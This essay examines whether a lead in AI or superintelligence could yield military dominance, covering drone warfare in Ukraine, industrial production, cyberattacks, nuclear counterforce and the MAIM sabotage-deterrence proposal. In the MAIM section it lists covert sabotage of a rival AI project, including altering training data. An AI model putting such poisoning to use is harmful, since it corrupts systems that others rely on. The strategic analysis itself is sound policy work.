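China's armed forces want AI. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of requests for bids that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. The requests covered every domain of war and included software to help commanders make decisions and to combine data from many sensors. But they show what the military hoped to buy, which may be quite different from what its units can use. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 in which defence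 experts discussed China's difficulties in developing and deploying AI. Adoption could therefore be slow on both sides, and it isn't obvious which would be slower.

### Electricity and general-purpose technology

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI with electricity. Both are general-purpose technologies, which means they keep improving, have uses throughout the economy, and depend on changes in other technologies for most of their benefits. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained very little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, which required rearranging the whole factory. Engineers built practical dynamos in the 1870s, but American manufacturing didn't feel the full effect until the 1920s.

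Armed forces were also slow to adopt radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. British warships carried radio by 1900, but the Royal Navy's worldwide network was still patchy in 1914. Aircraft got radios near the end of the First World War, and Germany didn't equip its whole air force with them until 1938. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority. Captains had commanded independently at sea, and radio let people on land give them orders.

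A general-purpose technology also favours countries with a broad industry behind it. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, German forces listened to Russian orders and captured about 100,000 men. One of the two Russian armies had only 25 telephones, yet Russia had some submarines as good as any in the world. Ding and Dafoe conclude that Russia's problem was its weak electrical industry rather than a general failure to adopt new weapons. They expect AI to favour broad industry in the same way, so a large supply of ordinary AI engineers would matter more to an army than a few star researchers.

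AI's main military effects will probably arrive faster than electricity's did. On electricity's timeline, they might not come until around the 2050s, but Ding and Dafoe themselves mention evidence that general-purpose technologies now take less time to raise productivity. Unlike electricity, AI can also already do some of the work of planning new factories and writing training manuals.

Their theory is also about the gradual improvement of a whole military, but Aschenbrenner's claim could be true even if most of the army never changed, because a few weapons might be enough. Ding and Dafoe themselves say that submarines spread much faster than electricity because they had a narrow purpose. The US Navy acquired the first modern submarine in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913. The atomic bomb was first used three weeks after its first test, because a specially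 trained bomber unit was already ready to drop it.

Specific weapons are hard to predict. In 1904 the American naval officer Bradley Fiske, who knew more about military electricity than almost anyone, wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". In 1911 a magazine predicted that the armies of 1950 would fight with waves of electricity that would consume everything for hundreds of miles. Aschenbrenner's forecasts of particular AI weapons may be no more accurate, although an invention that nobody has thought of could be more powerful than the ones he describes.

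### Opponents who hide and adapt

Weisiger argues that even a perfect intelligence would lose some battles, because enemies in war learn to be unpredictable. His main example of one great power outwitting another is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The German plan worked, but if the French and British had understood it sooner, they could have cut off the German army in the Ardennes. An AGI might find the best available plan, but that plan could still fail.

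Suppose a defender tosses a coin to decide which of two bases will hold its missiles, and the attacker can strike only one. The attacker has a 50 percent chance of hitting the missiles, however intelligent it is. If it gets enough weapons to strike both bases, the coin toss no longer protects the defender. Unpredictability is therefore a good defence against a more intelligent enemy but a poor one against an enemy with many more weapons, which makes production very important.

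Defenders spread out, hide and give up ground slowly. Weisiger thinks an AGI could find the route through such a defence with the fewest losses, but that losses would still be heavy. He also expects each side to attack whatever gives the other an advantage, so an army using AGI would constantly lose equipment, and how fast its factories could replace it would limit what the army could do.

### The drone war in Ukraine

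The war in Ukraine is the best recent test of how quickly countermeasures follow an innovation. Ukraine and Russia have both introduced new weapons and tactics every few months since 2022. The dates in the table are approximate because most changes spread gradually along the front.

| Innovation | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine uses Turkish TB2 drones against Russian columns, February 2022 | Russia organises its air defences, and TB2s become rare at the front by summer | About four months |
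| Russia launches Iranian-designed Shahed drones, September 2022 | Ukraine forms mobile machine-gun teams that autumn, and uses large numbers of interceptor drones from 2025 | Weeks for the guns, almost three years for the interceptors |
| Ukraine fires American Excalibur shells, which steer by satellite signals | Russia jams the signals during 2023 | Less than a year |
| Both sides use small radio-controlled attack drones in large numbers, 2023 | Both put jammers on vehicles and in trenches by early 2024 | About a year |
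| Russia introduces drones guided through a fibre-optic cable, spring 2024 | Ukraine builds its own by the end of the year, and both sides hang nets over roads in 2025 | Nine months to a year |

The Excalibur shell hit its target more than half the time at the start of 2023 and less than a tenth of the time later that year, according to Ukrainian assessments that The Washington Post reported. Fibre-optic drones were a response to jamming. They trail kilometres of thin glass cable that carries the pilot's signals, so they have no radio link to jam, but fishing nets are one of the best defences against them.

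AI has provided another way to counter jamming. In ChinaTalk, Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of *The Economist*, says that an average Ukrainian pilot hits the target with 15 to 20 percent of drones, and a member of an elite unit with up to 75 percent. Software that recognises the target and steers the drone over the last few hundred metres raises the rate above 80 percent, and a pilot then needs only about half an hour of training. At those rates, an average pilot would need five to seven ordinary drones for each hit, but little more than one with AI. If an ordinary drone costs $500 and the software and extra parts double the price, the cost of a hit falls from about $3,000 to $1,250.

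That easily meets CNAS's two conditions. AI here removes most of a step that normally takes a long time. Biddle found that the Coalition's technology worked so well in 1991 partly because the Iraqis were less skilled. If software can provide much of the skill, an army could give every new recruit some of the ability of its best pilots by copying a file.

Most of these advantages lasted a year at most, and none of them decided the war, which supports Weisiger. But Russia and Ukraine have similar technology, and each could examine the weapons the other fired at it. A leader in superintelligence might introduce new weapons much faster. If it introduced one a year and the rival needed six months to respond to each, the leader would have an unanswered weapon half the time. If it introduced one a month, the rival would always face about six unanswered weapons. The leader would then have to make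 and distribute a new weapon every month, which is far easier with software than with missiles.

### American and Chinese production

The country that leads in AI may not be the better manufacturer. *US, China race to build AI weapons* (Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian) reports that China displayed several drones designed to fly beside fighter jets at a parade in September 2025. Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme was behind. In March 2026 the defence company Anduril began making a similar drone at a new factory in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule and about fourteen months after announcing the site. The Pentagon asked for more than $13 billion for autonomous systems in its latest budget, and some researchers think China spends a comparable amount. Much of this spending is secret, so nobody can say for certain which country is ahead.

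China has a much clearer lead in small drones, because it makes most of the world's civilian ones. In November 2025 the US Army was buying about 50,000 drones a year and said it wanted at least a million within two or three years. Ukraine, with a far smaller economy, produced more than a million in 2024, many of them with Chinese parts.

The gap is even larger in ships. China builds more than half of the world's merchant ships by tonnage, and the United States builds about 0.1 percent. An American naval intelligence estimate that became public in 2023 put China's shipbuilding capacity at more than 200 times that of the United States. That ratio exaggerates the military difference, since most of China's capacity serves merchant shipping and the United States still builds better submarines. But in a long war, China could replace lost ships much faster than the United States could.

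China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, while the United States installed about 34,000. American allies narrow the gap, since Japan is one of the largest makers of robots, and South Korea and Japan build most of the ships that China doesn't. But both countries' factories are within range of Chinese missiles, and their governments might not want to join a war.

Fearon suggests that the most important military benefit of AGI may go to whichever country uses it to make its defence industry far more efficient. If so, China is closer to that goal than the United States.

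### Automated factories

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would soon make today's manufacturing balance irrelevant. He expects robot factories to multiply rapidly, so output would no longer depend on the number of workers. He thinks the economy could then grow by tens of percent a year.

Suppose two economies start at the same size, and the leader's grows by 30 percent a year while its rival's grows by 3 percent. The leader's economy would be twice as large after three years and ten times as large after ten. A twofold advantage would be important but ordinary, because the United States outproduced Japan by much more than that in the Second World War and still needed almost four years to win. At these growth rates, the leader would gain overwhelming superiority only if its lead lasted much longer than three years.

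The number of robots could grow faster than the economy as a whole. If the number of robots installed each year in the United States doubled annually from its 2024 level, it would match China's 2024 figure in just over three years and reach about 35 million after ten. The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. If the number doubled every three months, it would pass China's 2024 figure in less than ten months.

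Nobody has run a factory that builds copies of itself, so any estimate of its doubling time is a guess. Past mobilisations show how quickly human workers can expand production. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes when the First World War began, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year. Ford began building a bomber plant at Willow Run in Michigan in April 1941, finished the first complete bomber there in the autumn of 1942, and reached a rate of about one an hour in 1944. Going from an empty field to full production took about three years, in a country with the world's largest car industry and a government willing to pay almost anything.

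Superintelligence could greatly shorten the time needed to field new forces. It could find faults in a production line before anyone built it, guide inexperienced workers through each task while the first robots were still being assembled, and convert car factories instead of building new plants. Speeding up the supply of materials would be harder. China makes about 90 percent of the rare-earth magnets used in electric motors, including those in drones and robots, and it restricted exports in April 2025. The United States could open mines and processing plants or find a substitute, but equipping the first million robots would probably depend on Chinese magnets.

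A rapid expansion of factories would also be easy to see from space. China would have good reason to expand its own production as soon as it noticed, and its existing industry would give it a head start in everything that didn't require superintelligence.

### Cyber weapons

A cyberattack could avoid most of these delays. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* accepts that superintelligence might produce a way to get past cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. Such an attack is the most plausible way for a lead of only a few months to matter.

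AI models have already become good at hacking. In evaluations during 2026, the most capable ones found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and carried out long, multi-step attacks on test networks with little human help. A few years earlier, models had struggled with beginner exercises.

An armed force is a much harder target than most of these test networks. Its important systems often have no connection to the internet and run unusual software that outsiders can't examine. Operators also watch them and would respond to an intrusion by disconnecting machines or switching to backups. An attacker would need to disable hundreds of different systems at about the same time, because the first failures would alert the operators of the others. Breaking into one company's network doesn't test any of this, and no evaluation could without detailed knowledge of the rival's real systems.

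Cyberattacks have had discouraging results for the attacker in war. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, some of which the Ukrainian army relied on. Terminals for Starlink, another satellite network, began to arrive within days, and Ukraine kept fighting. Weisiger points out that Russia has had every reason to use its best cyber weapons since then but has not disabled Ukrainian society.

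He adds that even an AGI would have no reliable way into a system that is physically separate from other networks. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, did get into such a system at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, probably on infected USB drives, and destroyed about a thousand centrifuges around 2009. But it took years to prepare and depended on someone carrying it inside, and Iran replaced the centrifuges within months. Horowitz also cites Stuxnet as an example of how hard such attacks are, and thinks people overestimate how easily a government could switch off a well-defended network at will.

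This evidence comes from human hackers, and a superintelligence might break into hundreds of systems in the time people need for one. The rival's slowness in installing fixes would also help it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry worm used the flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts, many of which hadn't installed the fix. Armed forces can be even slower, because they have to test new software before using it in weapons. So even a rival whose AI could find most of the same flaws might remain exposed for months while its technicians fixed them.

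Fearon thinks a cyberattack on military command and communications would have temporary effects. But he accepts that a country able to disable its enemy's command, surveillance and targeting networks while protecting its own could gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least for a short time. If Chinese radars and communications failed for two days during a war over Taiwan, the United States could attack ships and airfields with the aircraft and missiles it already has, without new factories or years of training. It would need to have those forces in range beforehand, however, and to be confident that the failure was real, since a defender might fake one.

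## Whether a lead in AI could overcome nuclear retaliation

A cyberattack that blinded Chinese radars for two days might win the United States a battle over Taiwan, but China would still have its nuclear missiles. To dominate China or Russia militarily, the country leading in AI would need a first strike that could disarm the other side's nuclear forces.

Aschenbrenner only briefly discusses overcoming nuclear retaliation in *Situational Awareness*. He thinks better sensors and analysis could find mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines now in service. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), he also expects billions of tiny drones to disable the weapons.

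Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a much more detailed case in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* His argument doesn't require superintelligence. He thinks that by the mid-2030s, AI able to do most routine office work and programming could make military hardware cheap enough for a disarming strike to become practical.

### What the attacker has to do

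The attacker has to do almost all of the following within minutes:

- find and destroy the rival's missile submarines at sea
- find and destroy its mobile launchers, bombers and any hidden weapons
- destroy its missile silos, which are easy to find but hard to damage
- finish before the rival can launch on warning, which means firing as soon as it detects an attack
- cut the links between the rival's government and its surviving forces
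- intercept whatever the survivors launch.

In his June 2026 article for AI Frontiers, Pimpale argues that cost rather than physics has kept this out of reach, and that AI could cut the cost to a tenth. For example, a star tracker, the sensor that measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the rest of the price pays for research and testing.

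His own figures suggest a smaller saving. At the two rocket companies he examined, research and administration make up about 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require much cheaper parts and production, which he expects but can't show yet.

### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest targets. They can stay underwater for months, and seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them. In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other. A Russian Borei-class submarine carries 16 missiles with up to six warheads each, so an attacker that missed one submarine could face up to 96 warheads.

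In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study technology and security at the Carnegie Endowment, described how AI might help find submarines. It could combine data from sonar, satellite radar, intercepted messages and detectors that sense how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and find patterns too faint for a human analyst. Pimpale wants a large constellation of radar satellites to look for the wakes that moving submarines sometimes leave on the surface. Other satellites would use lasers, which he says could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather.

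The laser proposal looks optimistic. Water absorbs and scatters light, and the fraction that survives the trip down to depth d and back is roughly

e^(−2kd)

where k measures how murky the water is. In clear ocean water k is about 0.03 per metre, so about six millionths of the light would survive a return trip to 200 metres. In coastal water, where k can be 0.1 or more, practically none would. Better software can't recover a signal that never reaches the satellite.

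A satellite sighting also goes out of date quickly. A submarine moving quietly at five knots could be anywhere in an area of about 270 square kilometres after an hour, and in an area larger than England after a day. Pimpale therefore thinks the attacker would need underwater drones to follow each submarine continuously. Winter-Levy objects that most such drones have little endurance and can't communicate far without giving themselves away. Covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones.

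An attacker might not have to search the whole ocean, though. Chinese analysts have suggested using drones to detect American submarines as they pass through narrow waters, according to the Modern War Institute. The US Navy did something similar from the 1960s to the 1980s, when Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. It tracked many of them, but never well enough for a disarming strike.

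The defender can make tracking harder by broadcasting recordings of submarines or sending out drones that imitate them. Russia and China can also keep their submarines close to home, where their own ships and aircraft protect them. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon relays a suggestion that Russia could move missile submarines to Lake Baikal and China could move them to Lake Qinghai. Baikal is more than 1,600 metres deep, but Qinghai is only about 30 metres deep, which would barely cover a missile submarine.

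### Mobile launchers and decoys

Mobile launchers are trucks that carry nuclear missiles. In a crisis, they leave their garrisons and hide in forests, in tunnels or under bridges. The coalition's failed hunt for Iraqi Scud launchers in 1991 showed how hard mobile launchers can be to find, but satellites have improved greatly since then. Radar satellites can take images at night and through cloud, and AI can search those images much faster than people can. AI can also be trained on the many pictures of Chinese launchers in Beijing's military parades.

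A mobile launcher averaging 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres during the half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile. The attacker would have to bomb an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres to be sure of hitting it. If satellites kept updating the missile's aim until the launcher had to be within two kilometres of the aim point, the area would shrink to about 13 square kilometres, and one or two warheads might be enough.

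The defender would benefit from nets over roads and launchers that can drive faster. In a crisis, it could also shoot down satellites to open gaps in their coverage. Decoys may be its best option. If it had 200 real launchers and built nine convincing decoys for each, an attacker that couldn't tell them apart and used two warheads on each target would need 4,000 warheads, slightly more than the entire American stockpile.

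But a decoy has to behave like a launcher as well as look like one. *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) describes car insurers' phone apps that can use a car's acceleration and turns to detect whether the owner or a teenage child is driving. AI might similarly distinguish real launchers from decoys because the real ones get more guards and fuel. The defender would then have to guard and refuel its decoys too, which would make them more expensive.

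Edward Geist's *Deterrence under uncertainty* is the main source for the argument that seekers can't win this contest reliably. The attacker has to combine reports from many sensors into one picture, a problem called sensor fusion. If two sensors each report 20 vehicles, there are about 2.4 quintillion ways to match one list with the other. A computer can find the best match between two lists without trying every possibility, but no known method can quickly find the best match among three or more lists in every case. Fearon reports that Geist thinks the problem could be beyond even quantum computers.

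This is probably too strong as a general claim, because a good approximation is often enough when a problem can't be solved perfectly in the worst case. Winter-Levy doesn't go as far as Geist. Missing information is a bigger problem. If a real launcher and a decoy look the same to every available sensor, even a superintelligence can't tell which is which.

### Silos and warning time

Missile accuracy has already made silos vulnerable. The distance at which a warhead can destroy a silo grows with the cube root of its explosive power, so a warhead that lands ten times closer needs only a thousandth as much. Pimpale cites work by political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press on improved accuracy and argues that very small warheads could reduce the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands. That would weaken the moral objection that mattered to Truman.

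The rival might fire its silo-based missiles before the attacker's warheads arrived. Pimpale therefore imagines a surprise attack in peacetime, when the rival's mobile launchers are in their garrisons and most of its submarines are in port. Missiles from the attacker's submarines near the rival's coast could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes on a low path. He thinks the rival's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a response.

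Geography would make this difficult against China. Its silo field near Hami, in the western desert, is more than 2,000 kilometres from the nearest sea, the Bohai, which is shallow and almost surrounded by China. Pimpale also suggests orbital weapons disguised as something harmless, such as a space data centre. These would violate the Outer Space Treaty, and the plan would fail if the rival discovered them or raised its alert level for some other reason.

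### Command networks

Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to threaten a rival's nuclear command network. An intruder might switch off early-warning systems or block launch orders. But he describes hacking mainly as a way to gain time for an attack on the weapons themselves, because a country that lost contact with its submarines for a day would still have the submarines.

Estimates of the number of separate systems in American nuclear command range from 150 to more than 250. Some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground, which might survive even a direct nuclear hit. Fearon expects any government that feared AI hackers to isolate its systems more thoroughly and protect radio messages with printed tables of random codes.

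Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system that could pass launch authority down the chain of command or fire automatically if a nuclear attack destroyed the leadership. Cutting Moscow's communications might therefore help trigger the retaliation that the attacker wanted to prevent.

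Attacking the launchers themselves could avoid this problem. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* discusses using miniature drones to jam launch mechanisms with small explosions. According to the paper, the drones probably would not disable the whole arsenal, and dozens of warheads might survive.

### Missile defence and other ways to deliver a bomb

Defending a continent is much harder than defending a city against a few missiles. The defender has less than half an hour to detect the launch, tell the warheads from the decoys, and hit targets travelling at up to 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy says a system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years might stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles but not Russia's.

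Pimpale's answer is about 100,000 interceptors in orbit and thousands on the ground. The system would need so many in orbit because satellites in low orbits circle the Earth about every 90 minutes, so most would be in the wrong place at any given moment. If each interceptor cost $100,000, as in his example of what AI might achieve, those in orbit would cost $10 billion excluding launch, about 1 percent of the annual American defence budget. At $10 million each, they would cost a trillion dollars. Interceptors in low orbits would also need replacing every few years.

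A rival could see the constellation being launched and prepare to shoot down the part of it above its own missile fields. It could also build more decoys, or missiles that manoeuvre unpredictably. Laura Grego, a physicist whose work Winter-Levy cites, has studied this competition between missiles and defences in detail. Winter-Levy says most experts think it favours the side firing the missiles.

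Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that could avoid missile defences and carry a warhead thousands of kilometres to a coastal city. Fearon adds that a desperate country could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs. He seems to doubt that AI could detect every attempt.

Fearon and Winter-Levy both cite Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025 as evidence that weapons can get past a country's defences. Ukrainian agents smuggled drones deep into Russia in trucks, and the drones destroyed or damaged bombers that Russia uses for nuclear missions. The attack therefore also gives some support to Aschenbrenner's idea that small drones could reach a nuclear arsenal, though bombers parked in the open are far easier targets than silos or submarines.

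### The odds of destroying everything

Suppose a rival has 200 launchers, roughly the number of mobile intercontinental missiles that Russia has, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. Two launchers survive on average. The chance of destroying all of them is

0.99^200 ≈ 0.13

or about 13 percent. For a 95 percent chance of complete success, the attacker would need about a 99.97 percent chance against each launcher.

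| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 10 | About 1 in 28,500 |
| 99 percent | 2 | 13 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.2 | 82 percent |
| 99.97 percent | About 0.05 | About 95 percent |

This calculation assumes that the attacks are independent, so missing one launcher doesn't make missing another more likely. In reality, they would all depend on the same sensors, software and orders. At the other extreme, they might all succeed or fail together, giving the attacker a 99 percent chance of destroying all 200 launchers and a 1 percent chance of destroying none. On average, two launchers would still survive.

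Shared systems could therefore make a disarming strike much more likely to succeed than the first calculation suggests. This weakens Fearon's point that thousands of steps would all have to go right. But an attacker relying on one method would need to be very sure that it works, because one mistake about the rival's decoys could ruin the attack.

Command failures on either side can also change the result. In the earlier case of independent attacks that each have a 99 percent chance of success, the attacker has a 13 percent chance of avoiding retaliation. If a cyberattack had a 50 percent chance of stopping all the surviving launchers from firing until the attacker could destroy them, that chance would rise to 57 percent. Without the cyberattack, the attacker would need about a 99.7 percent chance of success against each launcher to get the same result. But if there were a 5 percent chance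 that a mistimed order from the attacker's own command would alert the rival, even perfect weapons could not raise the chance of success above 95 percent.

Missile defence might stop the warheads from a few surviving launchers. Two launchers, each firing one missile with three warheads, would send six warheads. Pimpale says the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit. Four interceptors aimed at one warhead would have a 96 percent chance of stopping it, and 24 interceptors, four for each warhead, would have a 78 percent chance of stopping all six. These figures also assume that each interceptor's chance of a hit is independent of the others. If each missile released ten decoys that looked like warheads, the defence would need 104 interceptors to aim four at every object.

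The attacker could not check most of these numbers in advance. It could test an interceptor, but not a simultaneous attack on every Russian submarine, and testing malware on the real command network might look like the start of a war. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust that the system had identified every decoy, and risk American cities on that judgment. A long record of correct predictions on other questions would help, but it wouldn't show that the system was right about this one.

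### Whether the rival could adapt in time

Pimpale accepts that defenders would respond, but thinks cheap interceptors would let the leader outbuild the defenders and that the leader's AI would find answers to new countermeasures faster. He estimates that the leader would need two to five years to turn a sufficient lead in AI into a disarming capability.

He puts the current American lead over China at seven months, far less than two years. That lead would be enough only if AI progress became much faster, or if the rival could copy the leader's models but not its satellites and interceptors. Fearon and Winter-Levy also point out that many countermeasures are cheap and don't require advanced AI. For example, a country can put its launchers in a tunnel without understanding its enemy's image-recognition software.

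According to Winter-Levy, dangerous windows of vulnerability could open if AI brings military advantages faster than threatened countries adapt. He thinks software is more likely to open one without warning than satellites or interceptors are. A rival can see 100,000 interceptors going into orbit, but might not know that an AI had just learned to find the rival's launchers in images the United States had been collecting for years.

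Such opportunities may have existed before. In 1983 a secret American study found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The US Navy was also tracking many Soviet submarines at the time. Even so, the United States could not be confident of escaping retaliation.

China and Russia are already making their forces harder to destroy. China's stockpile grew from about 350 warheads in 2021 to about 600 at the start of 2025. It has built around 320 new silos in three fields, and the Pentagon says more than 100 of them contained missiles by late 2025. An attacker that didn't know which silos were empty would have to hit them all. China is also building up its early-warning system, which would make a surprise attack harder, and its newer submarine missiles can reach parts of the United States from protected waters near China.

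Russia says it tested Poseidon and a nuclear-powered cruise missile in October 2025. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, so neither country now has a legal limit on how many warheads it deploys. Russia's forces are larger and more varied than China's, so the leader in AI would probably find China easier to disarm. But China is much harder to disarm than it was in 2020, and Pimpale's scenario is about a decade away.

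### A partial advantage in a crisis

Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the bigger and stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. Kim Jong Un, for instance, probably cares more about staying in power than any American president cares about removing him.

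The comparison can be put as simple arithmetic. If winning a dispute is worth v to a government and a nuclear war would cost it c, the highest risk of war it should accept is

r = v / c

Suppose Taiwan is worth 5 to the United States and 20 to China, and a nuclear war would do 100 in damage to each of them. The United States would accept a risk of war of up to 5 percent and China up to 20 percent, so the United States would back down first. If AI reduced the damage China could do to the United States from 100 to 25, the United States would also accept a 20 percent risk, matching China's resolve even though it still couldn't disarm China.

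Whether c would fall that much has long been disputed. Many academics think that losing two cities would be a catastrophe for a country even if it could have lost 20, so a strike that destroys 90 percent of an arsenal changes little. American policy, however, has long assumed that limiting the damage is worthwhile. Rodriguez, who interviewed Lalwani and Winter-Levy, summarises them as arguing that even a 95 percent effective first strike would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged. In the interview, though, she says that an attack with five weapons seems extremely different from one with 300, and Winter-Levy says the question is still debated.

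An American president would be very unlikely to start a war over Taiwan if they expected to lose five cities. But a president who believed nuclear war was already about to begin might strike first to save the other 295 targets. A partial capability is therefore probably of little use for planned conquest and most dangerous in a severe crisis. Fearon also thinks nuclear war is more likely to start from a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first than from a deliberate plan.

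The leader would also have to decide whether to reveal what it could do. Pimpale notes that an open display might make the rival give in without a war, but would also show it which countermeasures to build. A secret capability would be safer from countermeasures but useless for threats, since the rival wouldn't know about it. The leader could benefit from it only by starting a nuclear war, with the uncertainty that involves.

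### Fear of losing the deterrent

A rival might react to a capability that doesn't exist. The defence analyst Karl Mueller, cited in the introduction to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for stability than what it can really do. Similarly, Lieutenant General John Shanahan says in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to find submarines reliably could erode confidence in retaliation. Geist also thinks AI could have a huge effect on stability even if nuclear forces stay survivable.

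Goldstein and Salib argue that if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the AI race won't rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, they argue, the world becomes much more dangerous whoever wins, because countries will take extreme measures to preserve their ability to retaliate. They might let more officers launch missiles, or build systems that fire automatically unless someone sends a coded message at regular intervals. A weaker country could even threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory, hoping that the prospect of nuclear winter would deter an attack.

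Such measures would make a disarming strike harder but an accidental nuclear war more likely. The major powers say that people will keep control of nuclear decisions, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that these powers have not agreed on what that promise means and have no way to enforce it. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system.

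Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that countries confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to use AI in ways that could let a crisis escalate at machine speed. If he is right, the country leading in AI could make itself safer by leaving its rival's nuclear deterrent alone, but it would then have to give up the missile defences and submarine tracking that a strategic monopoly requires.

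Even if nuclear deterrence holds, the loser of an AI race might be defeated in distant wars, and Goldstein and Salib think the leader might start more of them. They argue that if China led, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory but probably couldn't use nuclear threats to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

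## Whether rivals would allow it and whether the leader could use it

Pimpale thinks the leader would need two to five years to turn an AI lead into the ability to disarm a nuclear power. A rival that expected this might attack the leader's AI programme before the leader succeeded. Even if nobody interfered, the leader's government would still have to get hold of the AI, trust it enough to start a war with it, and keep it under control.

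### The argument that racing invites an attack

Katzke and Futerman grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be decisive. They add that people who favour a race must also believe that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If both are true, China or Russia would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their survival and might risk a war to stop it.

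The attack would have to come before the system was finished, because afterwards the leader could defeat any attacker. It might be a cyberattack, a conventional strike or even a small nuclear one. The attacker would hope that the United States also wanted to avoid all-out nuclear war and would limit its response. Katzke and Futerman mention a war game about advanced AI in which countries that had fallen behind regularly started direct military conflicts.

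They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and reject all of them. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to. The United States might hide its progress, but China could watch its electricity use, construction, chip supplies and researchers. Or China might hold off attacking because it expected to win the race, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety work. Better security could stop China from keeping up by stealing the leader's models, but that would give China more reason to attack.

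People who believe that superintelligence would be decisive can't also assume that China would do nothing. The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that fear would lead China to attack. CNAS found that AGI doesn't guide China's AI community, and Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A government that puts survival first also has a strong reason not to bomb a nuclear power.

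Whether Chinese leaders would attack an American superintelligence project depends mostly on what they believe about superintelligence. Suppose they think there is a 20 percent chance that the project would end their country's independence, and that an attack would halve that chance. If they fear nuclear war exactly as much as losing their independence, they should attack only if the risk of starting a nuclear war is below about 11 percent. If they put the threat at 80 percent instead, and an attack would still halve it, they should accept a risk of up to about 67 percent.

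### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think this danger could keep the peace. Under mutual assured destruction, neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. They propose a counterpart called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which any country that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They believe the major powers are already in roughly this position.

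A rival could escalate in steps:

1. spy on the project through its staff's phones and messages
2. secretly damage it, for example by altering training data or making chips fail more often
3. openly attack the cooling or power supply with hacking tools
4. bomb the data centres or power plants
5. threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the victim of secret sabotage might not realise that anyone had attacked it.

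The leader could move its data centres underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The rival could attack during construction. An underground site would also be very difficult to expand, and it wouldn't stop hackers or disloyal employees.

To keep such a standoff stable, they want governments to agree not to build these bunkers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Countries, they say, should state which actions would provoke which response and let others inspect their projects. AI systems could carry out the inspections and, to protect a site's secrets, report only whether it was following the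 rules.

### Objections to MAIM

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied with *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, asked what would have to change for MAIM to meet the usual conditions for deterrence. Delaney later collected the main arguments on both sides in an article for IAPS, drawing partly on Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's response to critics.

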